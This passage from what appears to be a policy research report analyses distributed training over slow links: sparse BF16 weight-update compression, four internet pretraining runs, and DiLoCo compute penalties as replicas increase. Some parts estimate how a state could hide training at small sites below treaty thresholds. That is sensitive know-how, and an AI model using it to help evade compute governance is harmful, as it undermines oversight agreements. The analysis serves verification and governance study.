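The 14-minute broadcast was the slowest transfer in INTELLECT-2, and two methods from 2026 use rounding to make such transfers about a hundred times smaller. Trainers keep each weight as a 32-bit number, but generators use a 16-bit version called BF16, which has only two or three significant digits. A weight's BF16 value typically changes only when the weight moves by about 1/256 of its size, which is 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. A typical RL learning rate is 0.000003, and Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. The weight would have to move in the same direction for about 13 steps before the generators' copy changed.

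*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of BF16 weights stay the same from one RL step to the next, even though nearly all the gradients are non-zero. Its method, PULSESync, sends only the positions and new values of the changed weights, so the generators end up with exactly the same weights as if they had received the whole model. In a run over the public internet with a 7-billion-parameter model, each update took 108 MB instead of 14 GB.

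In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed the same effect in models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, including mixtures of experts. At least 98% of the weights stayed the same at each update, and the messages shrank by a factor of 60 to 101. For the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, a full set of BF16 weights is about 1,340 GB and would take 30 hours to download at 100 Mbps. An update compressed a hundredfold would take 18 minutes. Each generator still needs one complete copy of the weights at the start, but someone could deliver that on a disk.

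This shortcut doesn't carry over to pretraining, where learning rates are often a hundred times higher. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a single step could move a weight of 0.01 enough to change its BF16 value.

Spreading the trainers over several sites is harder. Miahi and Belilovsky ran DiLoCo between four RL trainers on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the models usually learned about as well as with data-parallel training. But they could use only four or eight inner steps between exchanges, whereas pretraining allows hundreds. With longer intervals, each trainer's weights move too far from the shared weights that the generators use, and training can become unstable. A second method, PULSELoCo, sends only the pseudo-gradient entries that would change a BF16 weight and uses error feedback for the rest. This reduced each exchange from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB with no clear loss in final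 accuracy.

Miahi and Belilovsky also estimated the bandwidth needed for 90% utilisation with a 7-billion-parameter model and 50 seconds of computing between exchanges. Sending compressed weights to generators takes about 0.2 Gbps, while compressed exchanges between trainers take 2.6 Gbps.

### If reinforcement learning takes a larger share

As RL takes a larger share of training compute, more of the work can run at small sites with slow links. If RL used half of all compute and generation took four-fifths of that, 40% of the total would need only occasional downloads of weights. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation's share to rise further as models reason for longer. They also note that consumer graphics cards, not just specialised AI chips, can handle generation. A state could skip pretraining by starting from a published model, as INTELLECT-2 did.

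When a task takes a model hours to complete, the weights may be updated many times before an attempt is finished. Nobody has shown that RL works as well with such long delays as it does with delays of two to four rounds.

The trainers still have the same memory limits as in pretraining. A state that hid its generators at sites with 16 H100s each would need either a larger site or a pipeline between several small sites to update the largest models those generators can run.

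## What has been trained across distant sites so far

Most of the tests described so far used small models, and many used simulated links, but a few groups have trained larger models over real long-distance connections. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a modest early run in 2021, in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished a job in 22 days that would have taken a machine with eight V100 GPUs more than three months.

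### Four runs over the internet

The table compares four later pretraining runs. Pluralis Research measured the compute for its own model, and the figures for the others come from the rule C ≈ 6ND. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-choice questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
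| Date | late 2024 | 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Sites | up to 14, with 8 H100s each | — | up to 20 at a time, most with 8 B200s | 330 volunteer machines in all, plus Pluralis's own |
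| Link speed | about 0.3 Gbps in use | — | 0.5 Gbps reported, probably more | 0.2 Gbps required |
| Method | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8-bit values | DeMo | SparseLoCo, H = 30 | pipeline with Protocol Models |
| Time spent computing | 82% | — | 94.5% | 42% to 87%, depending on the stage |
| MMLU score | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | — |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo almost as published. Each site held one replica on a machine with eight H100s, whose 640 GB of memory was four times what the model needed at 16 bytes per parameter. The replicas took 100 inner steps in about 38 minutes and then stopped to synchronise. Epoch AI puts the pause at 7 minutes, while Lidin and colleagues give an average of 8.3 minutes with 14 sites, the figure behind the 82%. In a ring of 14 replicas, each sends about 18.6 GB per exchange, so a pause of 8.3 minutes implies a working speed of only about 300 Mbps, which a small office could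 buy. The run used 250 times as much compute as the original DiLoCo experiment.

Epoch AI estimated that the same links could have supported a model eight times as large if Prime Intellect had sent 4-bit values for a quarter of the entries. Computing during the transfer, as Streaming DiLoCo does, would have roughly doubled the possible size again.

Consilience had used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 by the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested, but it scored lower on all seven of their benchmarks, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. Nous had not finished training it. Developers usually improve a model towards the end of a run by lowering the learning rate, and this checkpoint may have come too early to benefit. Some of the training data was also code or non-English text, which these benchmarks do not cover. DeMo may have contributed to the poor result,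 but it reduced quality far less in smaller controlled tests.

### How Covenant-72B worked

Covenant-72B is the largest of the four by model size and compute. Each participant supplied at least one machine with eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100, and trained a complete replica on it. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 1,150 GB, most of the machine's chip memory. SparseLoCo also has to store the remainder for error feedback, so each machine kept it in ordinary memory during the inner steps and swapped it with Adam's running averages at each synchronisation.

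Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn cryptocurrency, so the project had to check strangers' work. A validator ran small batches of text through the model with and without a participant's update and measured how much the update lowered the loss. Each participant had its own assigned text. If an update lowered the loss more on other text than on the assigned text, the participant received a negative score, because it had probably copied someone else's work. The software also rescaled the updates so no single one could dominate the average.

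This openness wasted some of the participants' computation. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the run used updates from only 16.9 of them, leaving out about three in ten. The 94.5% in the table does not include this loss, which a state training on its own machines would avoid.

The 94.5% also leaves out how fast the chips worked, which was roughly 24% of their top speed. Every round allowed a fixed 20 minutes for computing, in which a machine processed 30 batches of 393,216 tokens. That takes about 5 × 10^18 operations, and eight B200s could do about four times as many in the same time. The 24% is within the range of 17% to 55% that Epoch AI gives for notable training runs. Some machines may have finished early and waited for the 20 minutes to end.

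These settings also imply that the network was small. With an average of 16.9 replicas contributing, training on 1.1 trillion tokens takes about 80 days. The whole network therefore performed about 7 × 10^16 operations per second, equivalent to about 170 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

The company blog post *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) is misleading in describing the participants as anonymous people "on home internet connections", because a machine with eight B200s is data-centre equipment. The connections were probably faster than home lines too. As an earlier section explained, the reported communication time fits a download speed of 500 megabytes per second, not 500 megabits. A smaller run by the same group supports this. Its 15 participants trained an 8-billion-parameter model and needed 12 seconds for each exchange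 at the same stated speeds. If they used the same compression as Covenant-72B, each had to download about 3 GB, which takes 49 seconds at 500 megabits per second and 6 seconds at 500 megabytes.

Lidin and colleagues had to adjust the learning rates during training. Fewer participants joined than planned, so they held the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to give the run time to reach its token target. After about 110,000 inner steps the loss stopped improving, so they cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. A state could plan its number of sites in advance, but it too might find that settings chosen on small models stop working late in a long run.

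### Why the benchmark scores say little about the method

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, slightly above two models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, scored 65.6, and LLM360's K2 scored 65.5. Covenant-72B also used less compute than either. This comparison alone does not show that slow links make training more efficient.

The loss formula that Hoffmann's group fitted helps check how much of the difference in scores could come from the amount of training. The fourth column of the table gives the formula's predicted loss for each model if a single site had trained it on the same kind of text.

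| Model | Trained | Compute (10^23 FLOP) | Predicted loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | over the internet | 0.6 | 2.03 | 32.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | in a cluster | 0.8 | 2.02 | 41.7 |
| Consilience | over the internet | 2.9 | 1.96 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | over the internet | 4.8 | 1.95 | 67.1 |
| K2 | in a cluster | 5.5 | 1.94 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | in a cluster | 8.4 | 1.92 | 65.6 |

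Consilience and Covenant-72B have almost the same predicted loss, but their scores differ by 43 points. Both were trained over the internet with compressed updates, so slow links alone cannot explain the difference. INTELLECT-1 scores 9 points below LLaMA-2-7B, although the formula predicts nearly equal losses. That gap could come from DiLoCo, the training text or other training choices, and the scores are not enough to separate these causes.

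The training text is the most likely reason for Covenant-72B's good result. Nearly all of it was filtered web pages from DCLM. The last 14 billion tokens were higher-quality material, including instructions, code and mathematics. This final phase slightly lowered scores on some simpler tests and raised them on more complex ones. MMLU was also one of Covenant-72B's better tests. LLaMA-2-70B beat it on five of the seven benchmarks, and K2 beat it on four.

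After further training on conversations and worked tasks, the differences between the models were even less consistent. K2's chat version led Covenant-72B's by 79.0 to 63.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but Covenant-72B's led by 26.3 to 19.1 on the harder problems in MATH. A different choice of training examples could easily make a model worse at easy mathematics and better at hard mathematics, while a slow network is unlikely to.

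Such comparisons would not reveal even a large compute penalty. If SparseLoCo had wasted a third of Covenant-72B's training text, the formula predicts that the model's loss would have been only 0.02 higher, about as much as the difference between Covenant-72B and LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are not fully controlled and attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes. The scores do rule out a severe failure at this scale, since a method that badly damaged learning could not have produced a model this good. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

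Epoch AI compared INTELLECT-1 with other models on an index that combines many benchmarks. INTELLECT-1 scored level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from about the same time that took a similar amount of compute to train. This also suggests that DiLoCo did not harm the model much, but the Qwen model specialises in programming and is much smaller, so this comparison is not very informative either.

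### A run on consumer hardware

Pluralis-8B was the only one of the four runs in which no participant held the whole model. Protocol Models, described in the section on pipelines, compresses the activations that pass between stages. The replicas of each stage also have to stay in sync, and Pluralis changed how it does this after an earlier public run in 2025, which trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters. In that run, the replicas exchanged gradients compressed with PowerSGD at every step. The messages were small enough, but training had to wait for them at each step.

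In the 2026 run, each replica trained by itself, and the replicas of a stage occasionally averaged a small random selection of their weights in the background. Sending all of a layer's roughly 310 million parameters as 32-bit numbers takes 50 seconds at 200 Mbps, while sending a random 5% of them takes 2.5 seconds. A replica could take up to five steps before the average arrived. To keep the progress from those steps, it added to its current weights the difference between the average and the weights it had sent, instead of overwriting its current weights with the average.

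According to Avraham and colleagues, volunteers' machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. In separate tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training tolerated tenfold differences between the machines. The range was much wider than in Google's test of mixed chips, which matters for a state that has to use whatever hardware it can get. Learning suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the system removed the failing machines.

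But the run was small. Over 40 days, the volunteers' machines and Pluralis's own together did about as much arithmetic as 22 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Pluralis-8B is therefore good evidence that a pipeline can keep running on unreliable machines, but not that they can supply much compute.

### Plans for larger runs

No completed run over the internet appears to have exceeded Covenant-72B since March 2026. In April, Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network that had paid its participants. BlockEden.xyz reports that other members restarted the software and announced a 1-trillion-parameter model for May. They do not seem to have finished it.

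The plan was far more ambitious than "14 times the scale" suggests. If every parameter were used for every token, a Chinchilla-optimal model of that size would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B, and the network that trained Covenant-72B would take about 55 years to train it. Each replica would also need 16,000 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, more than ten machines with eight B200s each have combined. A mixture of experts would need less computation but just as much memory.

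Prime Intellect has partly returned to ordinary clusters. Epoch AI notes that the company trained INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting. That project was larger than INTELLECT-2 and combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

### Between a few large sites

Companies with a few large sites can afford much faster links than volunteers can. Google's long-distance test of Decoupled DiLoCo used 2 to 5 Gbps. In November 2026, Core Automation trained a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion parameters across two sites about 9,000 miles apart, connected at 25 Gbps.

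That distance is more than a third of the way round the Earth, but it adds little delay. A signal in optical fibre needs at least 72 milliseconds to cover it. Sending a 16-bit number for each of the 32 billion parameters at 25 Gbps takes about 20 seconds, nearly 300 times as long. If a training step took 5 seconds, exchanging gradients at every step would leave the chips idle most of the time. With one exchange every 100 steps, they would be idle only about 4% of the time, even if they stopped to wait for it.

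A run on two sites says little about a programme with hundreds, because quality falls as replicas are added.

### Over dedicated fibre

The largest developers can avoid the loss of quality by buying enough fibre to average gradients at every step. Google did this to train its first Gemini models across several data centres. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, and Microsoft has described how its customers can train one model across several regions of its Azure cloud. Researchers at Meta consider it increasingly impractical to put all the chips for a large run in one building or even one region.

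The main reason to spread training across sites is electricity. Epoch AI points out that a company may find it easier to secure 1 gigawatt in each of ten places than 10 gigawatts in one. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these limits are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect the sites.

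SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes three Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away. It expected Google to connect them with high-bandwidth fibre into a training cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would also be large, averaging more than 400 megawatts each. Runs of this kind are therefore not evidence about small hidden sites with ordinary links.

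Long-distance fibre may not need to be as reliable for training as it is for other uses. Operators normally design these links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning What Multi Datacenter Training Needs*, tested whether training needs that much reliability by simulating DiLoCo between four sites and a central hub. The main test trained a tiny model with 22,000 parameters and compared the results with training over a perfect link. Sending 5 bits per value raised the final loss by 0.4%, and sending 4 bits raised it by 1.8%. When each site missed 2% of the exchanges, the loss rose by 0.8%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

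Sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of values that a 1,000-kilometre fibre link could carry. Designing the link for 98% availability instead of 99.999% added only another 6%. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from quantisation (sending fewer bits per value), which methods such as Streaming DiLoCo already use.

The simulation also showed two ways in which an imperfect exchange can ruin a run. The first is a buildup of small errors. The hub updated its own copy of the model exactly but sent the sites a version of the update rounded to 4 bits, so its copy and theirs slowly drifted apart. After 40 rounds the loss was 1.8% higher than with a perfect link, but after 640 rounds it was 86% higher. The problem disappeared when the hub applied the same rounded update to its own copy. This correction adds no overhead, but the need for it would be easy to miss in an experiment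 with only a few dozen rounds.

The other danger is errors in the few bits that set the scale for a whole block of 32 values. Errors in individual values acted like ordinary noise, and training still worked with many of them. But a wrong bit in the scale can make the entire block far too large. In a run with a 70-million-parameter language model, an error rate of one in a million in these bits made training fail. Sites therefore need to check all messages and discard any that are damaged. The language-model run covered only the first few hundred rounds, so how many bits a language model needs late in training is still unknown.

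### The gap to the largest runs

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pretraining runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That was about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used. But the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, internet runs would match the largest runs in about five and a half years.

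The faster trend started from a very small base. Epoch AI counted a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, which implies that the first project used about 10^18 FLOP. One H100 could do that in about 40 minutes. Growth is easy to sustain at that scale because a project can expand a thousandfold just by recruiting participants with better hardware.

More recent growth has been slower. Compute rose eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year. That is no faster than Epoch AI's figure for the largest runs, so there is no sign yet that the gap with them is closing. Growth of 20-fold a year would have led to a run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, but none appears to have taken place. The record in any given year depends on one or two projects, so a single large run could bring compute back to that trend.

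The exact size of the gap is hard to state because the largest developers rarely publish their training compute. Covenant-72B used about 1/200 of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run and about 1/1,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the largest runs grew fivefold in the following year, the gap would now be about 5,000-fold, but companies can also improve their models without using more compute.

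Even an openly run research project has started a larger training run than those done over the internet. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) announced a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are used for each token. Training began in August 2026 and was due to take about three months. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), puts the planned compute at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, on 11 racks of 72 chips each. This is five to six times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

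Epoch AI estimated the throughput of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than the largest data centres could deliver for training. At that rate, training Covenant-72B would have taken only six days. The run's own settings imply a throughput of 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, so the gap may be more than 4,000-fold.

Epoch AI estimated that volunteer training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on comparisons with other large networks. Folding@home, which simulates the movements of proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's participants have invested about $30 billion in equipment, which would pay for a data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The lower end of the range is more plausible, because Bitcoin pays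 its participants directly and its machines cannot train AI models. A state would not have to recruit anyone, so its limit would be the number of chips it could acquire and hide.

Covenant-72B came much closer to the limits in proposed agreements than to the size of the biggest commercial runs. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. At the same pace, the network would have reached that level in about five and a half months. Each machine's eight B200s had the computing power of about 18 H100s, only slightly more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow at an unregistered site.

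## How much compute the method wastes

Training over slow links wastes compute in two ways. Chips sit idle while data cross the links, and the computation they do between exchanges improves the model less than the same computation would at a single site. Earlier sections covered the idle time, which faster links or less frequent exchanges can reduce. The poorer learning would remain even on a perfect network, because replicas that train apart do not take the same steps as one large cluster. It is measured by the compute penalty, which is the compute that distributed training needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute that a single site needs. Overall efficiency is the share of time that chips spend computing divided by this penalty. If chips compute 80% of the time and the penalty is 1.25, they achieve 0.8/1.25, or 64%, of what they could at one site with no delays.

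### Google's measurements

Charles and colleagues at Google made the most careful measurements. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both with data-parallel training and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas. They trained each model on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, and the DiLoCo replicas synchronised every 30 steps (H = 30). For each size and method, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes, plus outer learning rates for DiLoCo, and kept the best run. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, using settings predicted from the smaller models.

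The table gives the excess loss of DiLoCo over data-parallel training, computed from the published losses for most of these sizes.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 0.66% | 1.98% | 3.90% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 0.24% | 1.05% | 2.34% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 0.15% | 0.75% | 1.70% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 0.16% | 0.49% | 1.34% |
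| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.13% | 0.26% | 1.07% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.18% | 0.27% | — |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.19% | 0.29% | — |

With eight replicas, the excess fell from 3.9% for the smallest model to 1.1% at 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues concluded that DiLoCo improves relative to data-parallel training as models grow, and up to 2.4 billion parameters it clearly does. With four replicas, however, the decline stopped there. (The paper prints 0.18% for four replicas at 4 billion parameters, but its own losses of 2.230 and 2.224 give 0.27%.)

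The predicted settings may be the cause. Charles and colleagues predicted them in two ways, which gave losses of 2.103 and 2.086 for one-replica DiLoCo at 10 billion parameters. That 0.8% difference is almost three times the gap between four replicas and data-parallel training. The data-parallel run also used predicted settings, so better tuning could have widened the gap as easily as narrowed it. Charles and colleagues did not train the two largest models on eight replicas, so the 1.1% at 2.4 billion parameters is the last eight-replica result.

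### From loss to compute

A 1% difference in loss sounds small, but loss falls so slowly as compute grows that closing the gap can be expensive. Charles and colleagues fitted their DiLoCo results with a single formula for model size and number of replicas:

L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116.

Going from one replica to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, an increase of 2.4%. To cancel that, the model has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.0116/0.0985), or 1.28. The amount of text grows in proportion, so compute grows as the square of model size, and the penalty is 1.28², or about 1.6. For any number of replicas it is

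M^(2 × 0.0116/0.0985) = M^0.236,

which comes to about 5 for 1,000 replicas and 9 for 10,000.

The measured losses at 2.4 billion parameters give a smaller figure. Data-parallel loss in the same study follows 18.129 × N^−0.0953, so the 1.07% excess loss with eight replicas corresponds to a model 1.12 times as large and a compute penalty of only 1.25. The same comparison gives penalties of about 2.2 at 35 million parameters, 1.6 at 180 million and 1.4 at 550 million. The formula gives a higher figure at 2.4 billion partly because it assigns the number of replicas the same effect at every model size. Going from one replica to eight raised the measured loss by 4.0% at 35 million parameters and 1.5% at 2.4 billion, while the formula uses a compromise of 2.4% throughout. The formula also compares eight replicas with one DiLoCo replica, which performs better than data-parallel training.

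A more serious problem for large models is that the formula lets the loss fall towards zero as the model grows, although some loss is unavoidable because text is unpredictable. The data-parallel formula has the same flaw, which is already visible at 10 billion parameters, where the formula predicts a loss of 2.02 and the model reached 2.09. For a model of 91 billion parameters, which suits a budget of 10^24 FLOP, it predicts 1.64. That is below the 1.69 that Hoffmann's group estimated as the minimum for any model, though on different text.

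The same percentage of excess loss wastes more compute where the curve is flatter. In the formula from Hoffmann's group, a 1% excess corresponds to a compute penalty of about 1.25 at 2.4 billion parameters and about 1.7 at 91 billion. The excess therefore has to shrink as models grow for the penalty to stay constant. For four replicas at 10 billion parameters, the 0.29% excess implies a penalty of 1.06 on the fitted curve, or about 1.09 using the slope measured between 4 billion and 10 billion.

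### A harder baseline

DiLoCo with one replica saves no communication, but in the search up to 2.4 billion parameters it reached a lower loss than data-parallel training at every size, by 0.1% for the smallest model and 0.4% for the largest. The 0.4% improvement is equivalent to about 8% of the compute at that size. The gain comes from the outer momentum, which a single site could also use. Compared with a single site that uses it, the compute penalty for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters rises from a factor of 1.25 to about 1.35.

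Researchers disagree, even within Meta, about how much the outer momentum helps in general. Kallusky and colleagues reported a 1.5- to 2.5-fold gain. But Defazio, Mishchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs*, found that one-replica DiLoCo saved at most 6.3% of the steps on a model with 160 million parameters, and none with 128 inner steps per round.

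The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Kallusky and colleagues fitted curves of loss against compute over several model sizes and read off how much more compute AdamW would need to reach the same loss. Defazio and colleagues counted the steps until a run matched AdamW's final loss. Counting steps tends to give smaller numbers, because much of the improvement in any run comes near the end, as the learning rate falls. But Kallusky and colleagues also reported a run with 300 million parameters that needed 22% fewer steps, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

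Defazio and colleagues also proposed replacing one-replica DiLoCo with Generalized Primal Averaging, which mixes new weights into a running average at every step rather than at the end of each round, as DiLoCo does. It needed 9% to 10% fewer steps than AdamW on language models of 160 million to 8 billion parameters, and it beat one-replica DiLoCo where they compared the two. Single-site training is thus still improving, and some of its improvements may not carry over to scattered replicas.

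The best single-site method is the fair baseline for measuring what a state loses by dividing its chips, but ordinary data-parallel training is more useful for judging how a covert model would rank beside published models that companies trained with plain AdamW. Multiplying Meta's factor of 1.5 to 2.5 by Google's 1.25 would be a mistake, because DiLoCo with eight replicas also has outer momentum and would presumably have gained from it in Meta's setting too.

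### Longer intervals and more text

All these figures are for H = 30, and slow links may need much longer intervals. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model on eight replicas and tuned the settings separately for each interval. The data-parallel loss was 2.881, and the last column converts the excess over that loss using the data-parallel curve from Google's study.

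| H | DiLoCo loss | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.950 | 1.6 |
| 60 | 2.957 | 1.7 |
| 120 | 2.976 | 2.0 |
| 240 | 3.008 | 2.5 |

Doubling the interval to 60 adds little to the penalty, but an eightfold increase raises it by about half. That rise should be smaller for the large models a state would want, since Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerate long intervals better. They also found that the best outer learning rate rises with both H and M but hardly depends on model size. A developer can therefore choose it using small runs, which helps if they can afford only one large run.

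Sites with little memory would have to train small models on more text than is optimal, but this overtraining doesn't seem to make DiLoCo worse. Charles and colleagues trained on 1, 4 and 16 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount with up to four replicas, without retuning anything, and the loss curves for the different methods stayed almost parallel. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners. The model slightly trailed data-parallel training at 26 billion tokens but was slightly ahead at 1.3 trillion, or 650 per parameter, with average scores of 64.9 against 64.5 on text and 52.1 against 50.6 on images.

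As with the benchmark results discussed earlier, there could still be a compute penalty that these scores don't show. By the formula from Hoffmann's group, a difference of 0.01 in loss corresponds to about 10% of the compute for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on the optimal amount of text. If the model is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, the same difference corresponds to about 24%, because adding more text at that point lowers the loss so little.

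### A few large sites

With two replicas, the penalty is close to zero, even against the harder baseline. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo reached the same loss, 2.086, with one replica and with two. Streaming DiLoCo's two-replica tests are consistent with this, as is the benchmark parity that Decoupled DiLoCo achieved using eight learners. Core Automation's run across two distant sites suggests that developers now trust the approach with larger models.

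DiLoCo even has an advantage when a developer needs to finish a run quickly. Using more chips at once requires larger batches, and Charles and colleagues found that these hurt data-parallel training more than DiLoCo. As they increased the batch size, data-parallel training did worse than DiLoCo with two replicas, then four, and eventually eight. The penalties above compare each method at its own best batch size, so they overstate DiLoCo's disadvantage for a run that must finish quickly.

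### The nanochat study

One experiment suggests the opposite. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) used nanochat, a small open-source program that takes a chatbot through every stage of training. They pretrained a model with about 550 million parameters on eight replicas with H = 100, then trained it further on dialogues and worked tasks. They took a second model through the same stages with data-parallel training.

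The DiLoCo model's pretraining looked stable, but the model later scored poorly. After the last stage, it answered 24.7% of MMLU questions correctly, against 33.0% for the data-parallel model. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 24.0%, against 43.6%. Guessing would give about 25% on either test. Acker and colleagues then went back to the pretrained DiLoCo model and used data-parallel training for the remaining stages, but it still scored only 24.5% on MMLU and 24.7% on ARC-Easy. They concluded that DiLoCo had caused an "irreversible representation drift", meaning that training apart had damaged the model's internal workings in a way that didn't show up in the loss.

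A simpler explanation is that the model was much weaker. Its pretraining loss was about 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the data-parallel model's. On the curve from Google's study, a gap of that size at 550 million parameters means a compute penalty of roughly three to five, so the model had learned about as much as an ordinary one trained with a quarter of the compute. Small models often score no better than chance on such tests until they reach a certain level. Acker and colleagues did not put an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss through the later stages, which would be necessary to tell damage from weakness.

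Google's best eight-replica run at this size trailed by only 0.045, with H = 30. The nanochat experiment's interval and outer settings came from Google's study rather than a new search, although the experiment used a different inner optimiser, Muon, for part of the model. The SparseLoCo experiments described earlier had a gap of 0.18 for DiLoCo with eight replicas and H = 100, so the nanochat result is not an isolated case. With careful tuning, Horoi and colleagues kept the gap to 0.095 at H = 120, on a smaller model. DiLoCo can evidently waste most of a small run's compute when the interval is long and the settings are taken from another study.

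Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team responded to the study by pointing out that the nanochat model was already worse before its later training began, and argued that later stages do not close such a gap. In the test of further training described earlier, the team's DiLoCo model also kept pace on multilingual knowledge (43.3 against 42.3) and programming (22.6 against 22.0). Covenant-72B was also trained further on conversations without collapsing. Pretraining loss therefore still looks like a reasonable guide to how much a distributed run has lost.

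### Extrapolating to thousands of replicas

A state with many small sites would need far more than eight replicas, unless groups of sites could work together on each one. Epoch AI estimated from Google's data that eight replicas reduce effective compute by a factor of 1.5, and that "naively" 10,000 would need six times as much compute as a single site. Epoch doesn't show its calculation, but both figures fit a penalty of M^0.195, where M is the number of replicas. The measured losses for a model with 335 million parameters also give a factor of about 1.5 at eight replicas.

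Each penalty in the table is assumed to be a power of M, the number of replicas, and to equal 1 for a single replica. Small differences in the penalty at eight replicas therefore become large at 10,000.

| Basis | 8 replicas | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's joint formula | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| A penalty of 1.5 for eight replicas | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Losses at 2.4 billion parameters, against one replica | 1.35 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
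| Losses at 2.4 billion parameters, against data-parallel training | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

There is no strong reason to expect a power of M. Charles and colleagues tried three other formulas, and the one that best predicted held-out losses was L = A × N^(α + βM) + C, which has a floor, C. Its exponent changes in proportion to M, so a change that is slight at eight replicas is a thousand times larger at 8,000. The formula gives absurd results when extrapolated that far. They left finding the right formula as an open problem.

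### What happens past eight replicas

Horoi and colleagues filled part of the gap by training with up to 128 replicas, using H = 30 and a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Up to eight replicas, their results agree well with Google's. Their loss was higher than with data-parallel training by 2.4% at 178 million parameters and 1.6% at 512 million, while Google measured 2.3% and 1.7% for models of about the same sizes. Beyond eight replicas, the loss rose much faster than Google's formula predicts. The next table shows the increase in loss over one-replica DiLoCo.

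| Replicas | 178 million parameters | 512 million parameters | Google's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 32 | 7.3% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| 64 | 11.4% | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| 128 | 16.9% | — | 5.8% |

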